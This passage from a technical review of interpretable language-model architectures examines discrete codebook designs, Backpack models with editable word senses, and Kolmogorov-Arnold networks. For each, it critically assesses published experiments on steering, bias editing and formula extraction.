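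The measurements have serious weaknesses. Eaton and colleagues discarded about 90% of the heatmaps because they were blank, so the results describe only the remaining tenth. ResNet-50 was trained on photographs and may be unreliable on small patches of a blocky video game. The heatmaps show only where a code's information comes from, so they could miss a consistent meaning that isn't tied to one visible object, such as "it is getting dark". The researchers also didn't swap codes to see whether the agent's predictions changed in a sensible way.

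Their explanation for the result is more useful than the numbers for judging language models. Each vector that IRIS quantizes already contains information from the whole image, and training only requires the codes to reconstruct the image jointly, so it doesn't require the agent to reserve one code for water. The same reasoning applies to a transformer, where each position can draw on all the earlier text and training only requires the codes to jointly produce good next-token predictions.

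The result itself transfers less well, because IRIS has 512 codes at one point in the system, while the Wikipedia model has 10,000 in every head. The state-machine experiment shows that codes can acquire clean meanings without labels, at least when the data consist of a modest number of distinct states. Eaton and colleagues are right that discreteness alone doesn't guarantee interpretability, but they haven't shown that it never helps. We would learn much more from a similar test on the Wikipedia model, with codes sampled by frequency rather than by how interesting they look.

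### Discrete designs since 2025

Later work has taken the idea in several directions, and not all of it keeps the bottleneck. Liu (2025), in *Interpretable by AI Mother Tongue*, describes a two-layer news classifier that assigns each text one of 256 symbols at each layer. In the paper's example, a headline about a basketball championship gets symbol 227 in both layers, and the classifier labels it as sport. But the model combines the symbol with the original input:

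x_enhanced = x + g · W(z).

Here x is the unquantized input, z is the symbol's vector, W is a learned transformation, and g is a gate between 0 and 1. Liu interprets a high gate value as strong reliance on the symbol. But even when g is 1, all of x still goes through, so the classifier could reach its answer without using the symbol. Training also rewards symbols that match a single news category, so we may learn little more from symbol 227 than from the predicted label.

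*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) makes the connections discrete instead of the contents. Its Discrete Transformer replaces the residual stream with a list of separate variables, and each component appends a new variable instead of adding to existing ones. During training, each attention head converges to copying one value from one position, and each small feed-forward unit converges to reading just two variables. The researchers then test whether each head follows a simple rule, such as "copy the previous value", and search for a short formula that matches each unit. They assemble these rules and formulas into a readable Python program.

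This is closer to a full explanation than a list of codes, because it also describes the steps between the variables. But Zhang and colleagues demonstrate it only on small algorithmic tasks, such as computing whether the last two bits differ. Language would presumably need far more variables, and its rules would be far less tidy.

The closest successor to codebook features in a larger language model does not use discrete codes. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) trained models with 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Before each feed-forward block, their ParityTransformer rewrites the input as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary. To avoid storing that dictionary, the model calculates most features' directions from their index numbers. The sign of each coordinate in these directions depends on whether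 a certain subset of the index's binary digits contains an even or odd number of ones. This makes any two directions nearly perpendicular. The model searches through a hierarchy of features so that it doesn't have to score every one.

Unlike a code, each active feature has a continuous coefficient. This lets the model express degrees, but it also means the model could again store extra information in the exact values. Mack and colleagues found that positive and negative values of the same feature usually had unrelated meanings, so they count each sign as a separate feature. The bottleneck covers only the inputs to the feed-forward blocks, so it doesn't restrict what the attention heads read.

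The larger ParityTransformer reached a loss of 2.81 after training on 20 billion tokens, while an ordinary model of the same design reached 2.83 after 3 billion. After accounting for the compute used in each training step, the researchers estimate that training a ParityTransformer to a similar loss takes 8 to 14 times as much compute. They report that its features do at least as well as those of sparse autoencoders on several tests.

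Discrete codes have replaced written reasoning, but not activations, in models with 8 billion parameters. In *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) turn step-by-step solutions to maths problems into images of the text, then compress the images into sequences from a list of 10,000 codes. They train a language model to write these codes before giving its answer. On a set of school maths problems, a 4-billion-parameter model used about 6 codes in place of about 120 tokens of written reasoning. It got 62% of the problems right, compared with 83% for written reasoning and 27% for answering directly.

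People can't read these codes directly. A separate decoder translates each sequence back into text and sometimes inserts wrong details, such as "Ethan" for "Eliza" or miles for metres. Chang and colleagues consider these errors trivial because the arithmetic is right. But their evidence for readability consists of case studies, and a fluent decoder could produce a sensible solution even if the model had reached its answer differently. The layers that produce each code are ordinary transformer layers, with nothing quantized inside them. Among these designs, the 410-million-parameter Wikipedia model is still the largest language model with discrete codes inside its layers.

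## What does a Backpack language model gain by building predictions from fixed word senses?

A Backpack gives each word a fixed set of vectors. To make each prediction, it adds vectors from these sets and passes the sum straight to a linear output layer. The codes in a codebook model are also fixed, but later layers process them further, so a code's effect on the output is hard to calculate.

Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) introduced the design in *Backpack Language Models* to make edits more predictable. After "The CEO believes that", a language model tends to favour "he", and replacing "CEO" with "nurse" reverses the preference, so the bias seems to come from the profession word. In an ordinary transformer, a change to that word's embedding passes through many nonlinear layers and can have different effects in different sentences. Hewitt and colleagues wanted a single correction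 to the word to have a predictable effect in every sentence.

### From sense vectors to a logit

Each word has k sense vectors, and most of the experiments use k = 16. ("Word" here means a token.) A small network computes the sense vectors from the word's embedding alone, so after training a developer can store them all in a table. To predict what follows position i, the model computes

oᵢ = Σⱼ Σ_ℓ α_ℓij C(xⱼ)_ℓ,

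where C(xⱼ)_ℓ is sense ℓ of the j-th word and α_ℓij is its contextualization weight. The logit for a candidate word y is then oᵢ · E_y, where E_y is y's output vector.

An ordinary transformer calculates the weights from the text. For each sense number, the weights are never negative and add up to 1 across the words so far. With one sense per word and equal weights, the same formula gives the continuous bag-of-words version of word2vec, an early method for learning word vectors. The name "Backpack" refers to this bag of words, because a backpack is a more orderly bag.

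In a small example with invented numbers, the text so far is "river bank" and each word has two senses. The output vectors are (2, −1) for "flooded" and (−1, 2) for "lent".

| Sense | Vector | Weight | Adds to "flooded" | Adds to "lent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river, sense 1 | (2, 0) | 0.5 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| river, sense 2 | (1, 1) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| bank, sense 1 | (2, 1) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| bank, sense 2 | (0, 3) | 0.2 | −0.6 | 1.2 |
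| Logit | | | 3.7 | 1.0 |

The second sense of "bank" has a dot product of −3 with "flooded" and 6 with "lent". Multiplying these by the sense's weight of 0.2 gives −0.6 and 1.2. Overall, "flooded" is about 15 times as likely as "lent".

Now suppose a developer halves that sense vector. The logit for "flooded" rises by 0.3 and the logit for "lent" falls by 0.6. In another text, where the same sense has a weight of 0.9, the changes are 1.35 and 2.7. In general, multiplying a sense by s changes the logit of every word y by

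(s − 1) · α · (C · E_y).

The developer can calculate C · E_y once for the whole vocabulary. Only α depends on the context, and it is never negative, so the context can change the size of a sense's effect but can't reverse it.

This guarantee applies to one prediction on a given text. If the edit changes the word the model generates, the transformer receives different input from then on and may assign different weights in all later predictions.

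### What the senses cost

Hewitt and colleagues trained Backpacks of three sizes on about 52 billion tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They compared each with an ordinary transformer the same size as the one inside it. The benchmarks included LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from distant context, and BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a similar ungrammatical one.

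| Model | Parameters | OpenWebText perplexity | WikiText perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack, micro | 40M | 31.5 | 71.5 | 24.7% | 75.6% |
| Transformer, micro | 30M | 34.4 | 79.5 | 21.3% | 77.8% |
| Backpack, mini | 100M | 23.5 | 49.0 | 31.6% | 76.2% |
| Transformer, mini | 70M | 24.5 | 52.8 | 29.7% | 80.4% |
| Backpack, small | 170M | 20.1 | 40.9 | 37.5% | 76.3% |
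| Transformer, small | 124M | 20.2 | 42.2 | 34.9% | 81.9% |

The largest Backpack matches the transformer inside it on web text and beats it on LAMBADA, but it has 46 million more parameters, takes about 1.4 times as long to run and converges more slowly. The Backpacks' lead in perplexity shrinks from 2.9 to 1.0 to 0.1 as the models grow, although the senses add at least a third to the parameter count at each size. If the lead keeps shrinking this way, a larger Backpack would do worse than its transformer alone.

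The Backpack's clearest weakness is grammar. From the smallest model size to the largest, the transformer's score on the grammar benchmark BLiMP rises by 4.1 points, while the Backpack's rises by only 0.7. Hewitt and colleagues don't explain why. They trained only one model of the largest size, so small differences may not mean much, but the gap grows with each increase in size and reaches 5.6 points, which is hard to dismiss as noise.

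The model needs several senses per word. In shorter training runs of the 100-million-parameter design, perplexity fell from about 38.5 with 1 sense to 29.3 with 4, 26.0 with 16 and 24 with 64. Going from 1 sense to 4 added only 1.3 million parameters to a model of 74 million, so extra capacity can't account for much of the drop from 38.5 to 29.3.

A fairer comparison holds the total number of parameters equal. Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026) did this in *Differential Backpack Language Models* and found that the Backpack predicted text clearly worse than the transformer. With about 70 million parameters, the Backpack's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 24.60 and the transformer's was 21.09. With 350 million parameters and web text, the figures were 20.48 and 18.02.

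Most of the gap at 70 million parameters seems to come from depth. The Backpack uses some of its parameters for senses, which leaves room for only 8 transformer layers, compared with 14 in the ordinary model. An 8-layer transformer with 51 million parameters still had a lower perplexity, 23.38, than the Backpack, which contains a transformer of the same depth. Hewitt and colleagues' Backpacks did not have this gap, possibly because they trained on about 40 times as many tokens, and Backpacks learn slowly.

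### What the sense vectors contain

To inspect a sense, a person takes its dot product with every word's output vector and reads the words with the highest scores. Hewitt and colleagues found that a sense number often plays a similar role for many words:

- **Sense 3** promotes likely next words. For "pizza", it promotes "cutter" and "maker".
- **Sense 7** holds associations of names. For "Messi", it promotes "Argentina" and "Barcelona".
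- **Sense 12** promotes related words. For "tasty", it promotes "culinary" and "delicious".
- **Sense 14** promotes objects of verbs. For "build", it promotes "bridges" and "rapport".

The training objective didn't require the senses to take on these different roles. They may do so because one network computes the sense vectors for all words. The roles don't correspond to dictionary senses, and the researchers chose the labels after looking at selected words.

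A list of a sense's highest-scoring words can also miss its main effect, because every sense scores all 50,257 tokens and some of the scores furthest from zero are negative. For "developer", sense 10 makes feminine pronouns less likely, giving "She" a score of −15.3 and "herself" −15.1, but neither word would appear in such a list.

The researchers also compared the senses with people's ratings of how similar or related pairs of words are. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means the model ranks the pairs in the same order as people. SimLex and SimVerb measure similarity, and the other two datasets measure relatedness.

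| | SimLex-999 | SimVerb-3500 | RG-65 | WordSim-353 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack, sense 12 | 0.522 | 0.471 | 0.754 | 0.749 |
| Backpack, sense 14 | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.591 | 0.655 |
| Transformer, 124M | 0.478 | 0.363 | 0.634 | 0.681 |
| GPT-J, 6B | 0.492 | 0.374 | 0.766 | 0.673 |
| Best specialised method | 0.605 | 0.528 | 0.835 | 0.807 |

Sense 12 beats the word embeddings of GPT-J, a model about 35 times larger, on three of the four datasets. This is good evidence that individual senses contain organised information about meaning. GPT-J's embeddings are only the input to its 6-billion-parameter computation, and later layers could hold most of its information about words, so the result doesn't show that GPT-J contains less of this information overall.

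### Turning senses up and down

Hewitt and colleagues first used the senses to steer the topic of generated text. Given a topic label such as "sports", they scored every sense by how strongly it promotes the label's words. They then multiplied the weights of the highest-scoring senses, returning them to normal as the topic appeared in the text. For comparison, they steered their ordinary transformer with PPLM, a slower method that adjusts the model's activations as it generates text.

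A classifier labeled each text as on or off topic. MAUVE measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles human writing, with 1 as the best score.

| Method | On topic | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|
| Backpack, no steering | 7.4% | 0.92 |
| Backpack, medium | 24.3% | 0.90 |
| Backpack, strongest | 35.3% | 0.83 |
| Transformer, no steering | 6.8% | 0.95 |
| Transformer, PPLM medium | 23.9% | 0.81 |
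| Transformer, PPLM stronger | 37.7% | 0.41 |

At similar levels of control, the Backpack's text stayed much closer to human writing. But even its strongest setting missed the topic in nearly two-thirds of texts. That setting also wasn't very precise, since it at least tripled the initial weights of 40% of the senses in the vocabulary.

The gender-bias experiment is closer to the original motivation. The researchers found by inspection that sense 10 of many profession words favours the pronoun that fits the stereotype. They tested 40 profession words in 13 short prompts, such as "My CEO said that". For each prompt, they divided the probability of the more likely pronoun, "he" or "she", by the probability of the other, then averaged these ratios. An unbiased model would score 1.

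The Backpack started at 4.34. Removing sense 10 from the profession word reduced this to 2.88, and using separate prompts to learn how much of the sense to remove for each profession reduced it to 2.16. Hewitt and colleagues report these as reductions of 44% and 65% in the excess over 1. The ordinary transformer started at 7.02, and removing the difference between "he" and "she" from the profession word's embedding only reduced it to 6.72.

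The edit reduces bias but leaves a good deal of it. Some of the remaining bias could be in the profession word's other senses. Some could also be in the weights on the senses, because the Backpack's transformer still computes them from the original word, so the stereotype can still affect them. The test is also narrow, with one profession per prompt and two pronouns. The researchers don't know why the Backpack was less biased than the comparison transformer before the edit.

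Their third edit changed a fact. To make the model associate "MacBook" with HP instead of Apple, they replaced the part of each "MacBook" sense that promotes "Apple" with an equivalent part promoting "HP". If a and h are the output vectors of "Apple" and "HP", both scaled to length 1, the new sense vector is

C + (C · a)(h − a).

A sense unrelated to Apple has C · a = 0 and stays the same. In one sample, the edited model continued a sentence about the MacBook with "HP has continued with its Linux-based computing strategy". A few samples like this show that the edit can work, but the researchers didn't measure how often it does or what else it changes.

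*Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (Hewitt, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests such edits more systematically. The editor gets one simple example of each desired change, such as "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis". The edited model is then tested on more complicated texts that require the same knowledge, with a strict limit on how much its other behaviour may change. The paper's method picks about ten sense vectors for each example and trains only those. In one comparison, it improved results by 4.8%, against 0.3% for other fine-tuning methods. The researchers also added the changes from an edited Backpack to GPT-J's predictions. In one setting, this improved GPT-J by 4.1%, compared with 1.0% from editing GPT-J itself. The gains are small in absolute terms, but they suggest that the senses are a good place to make limited changes.

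### Why did the model choose those senses?

The sense table can show how "bank" raised the logit for "lent", but not why the second sense of "bank" got a weight of 0.2. An ordinary transformer computes that weight, and this opaque part has 124 million of the 170 million parameters in the Backpack of that size.

The transformer also has a lot of freedom in choosing the weights. With 16 senses per word, 48 words of context supply 768 sense vectors, as many as the output has dimensions. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that if enough of these vectors are linearly independent, a sufficiently complex transformer could treat them as an arbitrary basis. The weights can't be negative, which rules out some combinations, but low perplexity still isn't evidence that the senses are meaningful, just as high accuracy wasn't evidence of meaningful concepts in image classifiers. That evidence has to come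 from the word lists, the similarity ratings and the edits.

An explanation can also have thousands of parts, because a full context of 512 tokens supplies 8,192 sense vectors for each prediction. Skianis and colleagues tested shorter explanations by finding the ten largest contributions to the correct word's logit at 300 points in Wikipedia text. In an ordinary Backpack, removing all ten made the correct word about 33 times less likely, while removing ten at random made almost no difference. Keeping only the ten largest made the correct word about 4 times less likely. These ten contributions are therefore a useful but incomplete summary of most predictions.

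Skianis and colleagues also removed the contributions one at a time, and each time the logit changed by exactly the predicted amount. This confirms that the software implements the formula, but the result would be the same even if no one could interpret the Backpack's senses.

Hewitt and colleagues say that Backpacks are not inherently interpretable, and they "believe no architecture is." In their view, an architecture provides tools, and the Backpack's useful tool is its guarantee about how senses affect predictions. This claim is more modest than those of most developers of interpretable models, and it fits the evidence well. How much the guarantee helps depends on whether some sense isolates the thing a person wants to change.

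### Letting context subtract a sense

An ordinary Backpack can't give a sense a negative weight. In the "river bank" example, the lowest weight it can give the financial sense of "bank" is zero, which removes that sense's effect on the prediction. With a weight of −0.2, the same sense would add 0.6 to the score for "flooded" and subtract 1.2 from the score for "lent".

Skianis and colleagues allow this by computing two sets of weights and subtracting one from the other:

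A_ℓ = softmax(first scores) − λ_ℓ · softmax(second scores).

The model learns both sets of scores and a strength λ_ℓ for each sense number. The output is still a weighted sum of sense vectors, so a person can calculate each contribution exactly. The second set adds less than 1% to the parameter count but slows training by 12–16%.

The table shows perplexities for models with nearly equal numbers of parameters. The first row uses Wikipedia text and the others use web text, so perplexities in different rows aren't comparable.

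| Parameters | Transformer | Ordinary Backpack | Signed Backpack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 21.09 | 24.60 | 23.52 |
| 170M | – | 23.84 | 23.15 |
| 350M | 18.02 | 20.48 | 19.96 |

Signed weights, made by subtracting one set of weights from another, close 31% of the gap between the ordinary Backpack and the transformer at the smallest size and 21% at the largest. Adding the two sets instead gave only 28% of that improvement, so most of it depends on negative weights. But negative weights aren't enough by themselves, since Cog Attention, another way of producing them, did no better than the ordinary Backpack.

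The researchers argue that the linear output worsens predictions only slightly. Adding a small nonlinear network after the weighted sum improved perplexity by only 0.43 and made the breakdown into senses badly inaccurate. They therefore attribute 18% of the remaining gap to linearity and the rest to the missing layers. However, one small network can recover only part of the performance lost to linearity, so 18% is better read as a minimum. The signed Backpack's result is still encouraging, since it came within 0.14 of a transformer with the same 8 layers.

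The best illustration is the word "bank". When the context changed from rivers to finance, the weight on its river sense fell from −0.10 to −0.50, and the weight on its finance sense rose from 0.33 to 0.46. The model appears to identify which meaning applies and cancel the other.

Further tests don't support that as a general explanation. Removing the subtraction from a trained model raised its perplexity from 23.5 to 350, but the damage was slightly greater after words with one dictionary meaning than after words with eight or more. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, neither kind of Backpack did much better than guessing, and signed weights gave no measurable advantage. Even the hidden states of the transformers inside these models scored only 56–58%, so the models may be too small for this test.

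Signed weights also weaken the original guarantee. In these models, 45% of the total weight is negative, and every sense number gets both positive and negative weights depending on the context. The same sense of "bank" can therefore promote "lent" in one sentence and suppress it in another. A developer who halves the sense knows the proportions of the effect in advance, but not its direction.

This matters less for someone who edits the weights while the model runs. Skianis and colleagues reduced gender bias by making the weights on a profession's most gendered sense negative. They measured bias as the average gap between the log-probabilities of "he" and "she", and also measured how much the model's other predictions changed. At 170 million parameters, bias fell from 1.92 to 1.16 in the signed Backpack and from 1.74 to 1.19 in the ordinary one. The two ended up almost equally biased, but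 the signed model's other predictions changed less than a third as much. At 70 million parameters, the ordinary Backpack did better.

### Chinese characters and other languages

A Backpack attaches meanings to tokens, which suits English because English tokens are often whole words. Most Chinese words have several characters, and a character's meaning may have little to do with the word's meaning. In *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models*, Sun and Hewitt (2023) trained Backpacks with single characters as tokens to see whether the design still works.

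The 134-million-parameter Backpack had a perplexity of 9.18, slightly worse than the 8.87 of a transformer with 104 million. At a smaller size, the Backpack was slightly better, with 16.25 against 16.66. The Backpack also did worse relative to the transformer at the larger size in English, but there it had not yet fallen behind. Training was also less stable, because nothing limits the size of the weighted sum, and a batch of poor-quality text could make the sense vectors change violently.

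The senses of a word's characters combine in sensible ways. The word for "beach" consists of the characters for "sand" and "beach". When Sun and Hewitt gave the first character's senses four times their usual weight relative to the second's, the model became 1.42 times as likely to continue with the character for "castle" and 0.62 times as likely to continue with "sea". Averaging the senses of a word's characters also matched human similarity ratings better than averaging a transformer's character embeddings. The correlations on two datasets were 0.38 and 0.43 for the senses, compared with 0.23 and 0.33 for the embeddings. Older methods that learn vectors for whole words scored 0.56 or more.

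Edits worked less consistently than in English. Removing sense 15 from one character of the word for "soldier" cut its pronoun ratio from 58 to 21, and for "police" the ratio fell from 24 to 9. However, the researchers had measured sense 3 as the most biased, and reducing it helped only with "police". They suspect that gender information is spread over several senses.

Cruz, Adelani and Aji (2026), in *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation*, use senses to adapt an English Backpack to another language. Their method, SENSIA, trains on sentences paired with their translations. The training makes the average sense mixture of a sentence similar to that of its translation, does the same for the transformer's hidden states, and teaches the model to predict text in the new language.

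The researchers tested SENSIA in Estonian, Indonesian, Swahili and Turkish on three multiple-choice benchmarks. Across ten combinations of benchmark and language, it averaged 43.8%, compared with 41.4% for a method that aligns only hidden states and 40.2% for an English GPT-2 fine-tuned on the same data. Models that other researchers had trained from scratch in each language averaged 44.3%, using 2 to 4 times as much text in that language.

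These scores are all low, since guessing would average 40%. Cruz and colleagues tuned the scoring settings for SENSIA and applied the same settings to the two adapted baselines, which could account for part of SENSIA's lead. The best evidence that the senses help is an ablation in Indonesian, where dropping the sense part of the training lowered the average score from 44.5% to 42.0%. The method saves some data, but it still needs an English model and up to two million translated sentence pairs.

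The same work suggests that one sense per word is not enough to explain a prediction. When the researchers kept only the most heavily weighted sense of each word, the Swahili model's perplexity rose from about 20 to over 6,000. The model never saw such inputs in training, which exaggerates the damage, but its predictions evidently rely on mixtures of senses.

To test scaling, Cruz and colleagues trained English Backpacks around transformers of 124, 345 and 762 million parameters. The last is the largest Backpack in any of these experiments. After both were adapted to Indonesian and Swahili, it scored an average of 2.2 points higher than the smallest model. The researchers didn't compare it with an ordinary transformer of its size, so the largest direct comparison is still the one at 350 million parameters, where the Backpack was clearly behind.

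### Adding senses to a finished model

Most good language models are ordinary transformers, and training a Backpack from scratch to replace one would be expensive. In *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, Cruz and Aji (2026) instead tried converting SmolLM2-360M, a small open model that was already trained, by replacing its final hidden vector with a weighted sum of senses. The last column shows how often the model's top answer was right in a test of factual recall.

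| Model | Perplexity | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.1 | 31.6% |
| Converted, further training | 356.9 | 7.0% |
| Converted, trained to imitate the original | 196.3 | 4.2% |
| Same, with the original weights frozen | 236.9 | 12.5% |

To explain the failure, Cruz and Aji collected 10,000 of the original model's final hidden vectors, each with 960 numbers, and measured how much of their variation lies along the most important directions. The top 32 directions, as many as the converted model has senses, capture 84.9% of the variation. Capturing 95% takes 287 directions, and 99% takes 697. Cruz and Aji conclude that a practical number of senses can't cover the space the original model uses.

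This explanation is weaker than it looks, because the measurement uses one set of 32 directions for all the text, whereas each word in a Backpack has its own 32 vectors, so even a short sentence supplies hundreds. Cruz and Aji acknowledge that their measurements don't prove conversion is impossible. Backpacks with only 16 senses per word also do reasonably well when trained from scratch. But reducing the senses from 32 to 8 in the frozen version raised perplexity from 237 to 826, so capacity does seem to be part of the problem.

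Their solution, ACROS, leaves the original model alone and adds the senses beside it:

H = B + g · M.

B is the original hidden vector, M is a weighted sum of senses, and g is a single learned number that starts at zero. Training updates only the new parts, which add 131 million parameters to a 362-million-parameter model. The resulting model has a perplexity of 25.09, essentially the same as before.

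ACROS keeps this performance because its senses contribute very little to its predictions. After training, g is −0.05, and the researchers report a contribution ratio of 1.745%, apparently the size of the sense term relative to the original vector. Nearly all of each prediction comes through B, a side channel that contains the whole original model. ACROS therefore can't explain the model's predictions the way a Backpack partly can. Because g is negative, raising a sense's weight also lowers the logits of the words its vector points towards.

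The senses may still be useful for reading and steering the model. Cruz and Aji used them to choose the right dictionary meaning of words in context, and got an F1 score of 64.95 out of 100. The original model's hidden vectors scored 63.75 by the same method, so the model already contained nearly all of this information. Always choosing the first meaning listed in the dictionary scores 65.2.

To test steering, Cruz and Aji increased one sense of a word by 20% and checked whether this raised the probability of substitutes that people had suggested for the word. When they used the correct answers to choose the best sense, the probability always rose, but by only about 0.16% on average. Changing a single coordinate of the hidden vector had 6.2 times the effect but disturbed the model's predictions 31 times as much, measured by KL divergence. They conclude that steering with senses is more precise.

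Their numbers don't support this. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the size of the change, so shrinking the coordinate edit by a factor of 6.2 would cut its disturbance by a factor of about 39. That would make it slightly less disruptive than the sense edit for the same effect. Senses do have a practical advantage because, unlike a coordinate, each one belongs to a particular word and people can look up what it resembles.

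A larger base model made the added senses less useful. With a 1.7-billion-parameter version of SmolLM2, the best sense's correlation with human ratings of word relatedness fell from 0.49 to 0.33, and steering had about half the effect. Cruz and Aji think this is because a better model gains less from the extra path, so it learns to use the path less. They suggest rewarding the model for using its senses, but they haven't yet tested this.

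## Can a Kolmogorov-Arnold network be read as a formula?

A Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) has a learned curve, or edge function, on each connection, and each node only adds its inputs. If a person recognises every curve as a named function, such as a sine or a square, they can write the whole network as a formula. Unlike a Backpack, a KAN written this way would have no hidden part.

### The theorem and an old objection

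In the 1950s, the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved that continuous functions of one variable, together with addition, are enough to build any continuous function f of n variables on a bounded region:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q Φ_q( Σ_p φ_{q,p}(x_p) ),

where q runs from 1 to 2n + 1 and p from 1 to n. For two variables, this means ten inner functions φ, which feed five sums, and five outer functions Φ.

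The theorem could help machine learning because curves are much easier to learn than functions of many variables, but the curves aren't guaranteed to be smooth. They can be jagged at every scale, like a fractal, and then a network may be unable to learn them from data. In *KAN*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trace this objection to a 1989 paper by Girosi and Poggio, whose title calls Kolmogorov's theorem irrelevant.

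Liu and colleagues build networks from the same parts as the theorem, but allow any number of layers and nodes and require the curves to be smooth. Extra layers can help keep the curves smooth. For example, three layers of smooth curves can represent exp(sin(x₁² + x₂²) + sin(x₃² + x₄²)), but two may not be enough.

This change also means the theorem's guarantee no longer applies. Liu and colleagues know of no version of the theorem for deeper networks, and their accuracy result assumes that a smooth representation exists. They expect most functions in science to have one, which is plausible, but they can't prove it. The theorem inspired KANs, but it doesn't guarantee that a trained KAN will have readable curves.

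### Curves instead of weights

If xᵢ are the values in one layer of a KAN, and φⱼᵢ is the edge function from node i to node j, the value of node j in the next layer is

x′ⱼ = Σᵢ φⱼᵢ(xᵢ).

Each edge function has the form

φ(x) = w_b · x/(1 + e⁻ˣ) + w_s · Σₘ cₘ Bₘ(x).

The w_b term is a fixed curve that looks like a smoothed ReLU. The rest is a spline, a flexible curve made of short cubic pieces. The designer divides the input range into G intervals. Each Bₘ is a fixed bump that covers a few neighbouring intervals, and training sets its height cₘ. Training uses the same gradient methods as for an ordinary network, but also shifts the intervals when an edge's inputs move outside them.

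A cubic spline on G intervals has G + 3 heights, so a KAN with L layers of N nodes has roughly N²L(G + 3) parameters, compared with N²L for an ordinary network of the same shape. With ten intervals and the two scales w_b and w_s, each connection has 15 parameters instead of one. Liu and colleagues argue that KANs can make up for this on small scientific problems by using far fewer nodes.

### Multiplication with six curves

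A KAN has no way to multiply two inputs directly, but it can use the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2.

This takes two hidden nodes, A and B, and six edge functions. Here is the calculation for x = 3 and y = 4:

| Edge | Function | Value |
|---|---|---|
| x to A | x | 3 |
| y to A | y | 4 |
| x to B | x² | 9 |
| y to B | y² | 16 |
| A to output | A²/2 | 24.5 |
| B to output | −B/2 | −12.5 |

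Liu and colleagues trained a KAN with five hidden nodes to multiply two numbers, x and y. After they removed the unneeded nodes, two were left, connected by three straight lines and three parabolas that follow the identity xy = (A² − B)/2, where A = x + y and B = x² + y². If x is 3 and y is 4, A is 7, B is 25, and the output is 12. Someone looking at the plots of these functions could work out the identity from them.

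The same six edges could also compute (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, with four lines and two parabolas. For positive numbers, a single hidden node is enough, because xy = exp(log x + log y). These are all correct formulas for the same function, but if the data came from an unknown physical process, a reader might take each one as evidence for a different mechanism.

### From a trained network to a formula

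Liu and colleagues' procedure for reading a KAN has five steps:

1. Train the network with a penalty that favours a few small edge functions.
2. Delete any hidden node whose largest incoming or largest outgoing function has an average size of 0.01 or less.
3. Plot the remaining functions, drawing the small ones faintly.
4. Replace each curve with a named function f, choosing a, b, c and d so that c·f(ax + b) + d fits the curve. A person can choose f, or the software can suggest candidates.
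5. Retrain the network, adjusting only these four numbers for each edge.

The penalty in step 1 is the sum of the edge functions' average sizes plus the entropy of their shares of that sum. Two functions of size 1 have the same total size as one of size 2 and one of size 0. But the entropy is 0.69 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the penalty is lower when one function accounts for the whole total. Liu and colleagues found that penalising size alone didn't remove enough edges.

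"KAN: Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks" demonstrates the procedure on data from exp(sin(πx) + y²). Four of the five hidden nodes are unnecessary, and the three remaining curves look like a sine, a parabola and an exponential. Retraining then gives 1.0e^(1.0y² + 1.0 sin(3.14x)). The error falls to the limit of the computer's precision, which confirms that the formula is right. Real measurements contain noise, so the error can't fall that far and can't confirm a formula as clearly.

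### Rediscovering a fact about knots

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space. Mathematicians tell knots apart using invariants, properties that stay the same however someone bends the loop without cutting it. A team at DeepMind had already trained an ordinary network to predict one invariant, the signature, from 17 others. They identified three important inputs: a length λ, and the real and imaginary parts, μᵣ and μᵢ, of another quantity. Mathematicians then noticed that the signature closely follows λμᵣ/(μᵣ² + μᵢ²), which they called the slope, and proved a theorem connecting the two.

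Liu and colleagues repeated the task with a KAN that had one hidden node and about 200 parameters. It was right for 81.6% of knots, compared with 78.0% for DeepMind's network, which had about 300,000 parameters. They note that another group later reached 80% with an ordinary network of 60 parameters, so the small size isn't unique to KANs.

The plot showed at a glance that the same three inputs mattered most, but it showed μᵣ as more important than μᵢ, the reverse of DeepMind's finding. Liu and colleagues checked this by training on each input alone, and got 65.0% accuracy with μᵣ and 43.8% with μᵢ.

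Getting a formula was harder:

| Formula | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mathematicians' slope | 83.1% |
| KAN with no hidden nodes | 62.6% |
| KAN with one hidden node | 71.9% |
| KAN with two hidden nodes | 84.0% |
| Same, converted to a ratio of polynomials | 82.8% |
| Separate KANs for numerator and denominator | 77.8% |

The most accurate formula agrees almost perfectly with the slope (r² = 0.997), but it is a tangle of sines, tangents and nested exponentials in which nobody would recognise the slope. Liu and colleagues got something similar to the slope only by requiring a ratio of polynomials:

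4.76λμᵣ / (3.09μᵢ + 6.05μᵣ² + 3.54μᵢ²).

They already knew that the answer was a ratio. Someone working on an open problem would have had to guess this.

Their other knot experiment is more convincing because they didn't tell the network which invariant to predict. They mixed real knots with fake ones, made by shuffling each invariant across the dataset, and trained KANs to tell them apart. They fixed the last edge function as a narrow bump centred on zero, so the network could call a knot real only if its other curves added up to nearly zero. In some of the 200 runs, three of the curves looked like logarithms, which gave

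−log V + log μᵣ + log λ = 0, or V = μᵣλ,

where V is an invariant called the cusp volume. This equation is easy to read from the plot, but it is true by definition. The other runs found the signature relation again or a well-known inequality. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they discovered nothing new.

### Trapped electrons

Disorder in a material can trap electrons, an effect called Anderson localization. In some models, a boundary called the mobility edge separates the energies at which electrons are trapped from those at which they spread out. Liu and colleagues chose three models whose mobility edges physicists had already worked out exactly. They trained KANs on simulated data to predict whether an electron is trapped. They then describe how a hypothetical student, Alice, would extract the formula for the mobility edge.

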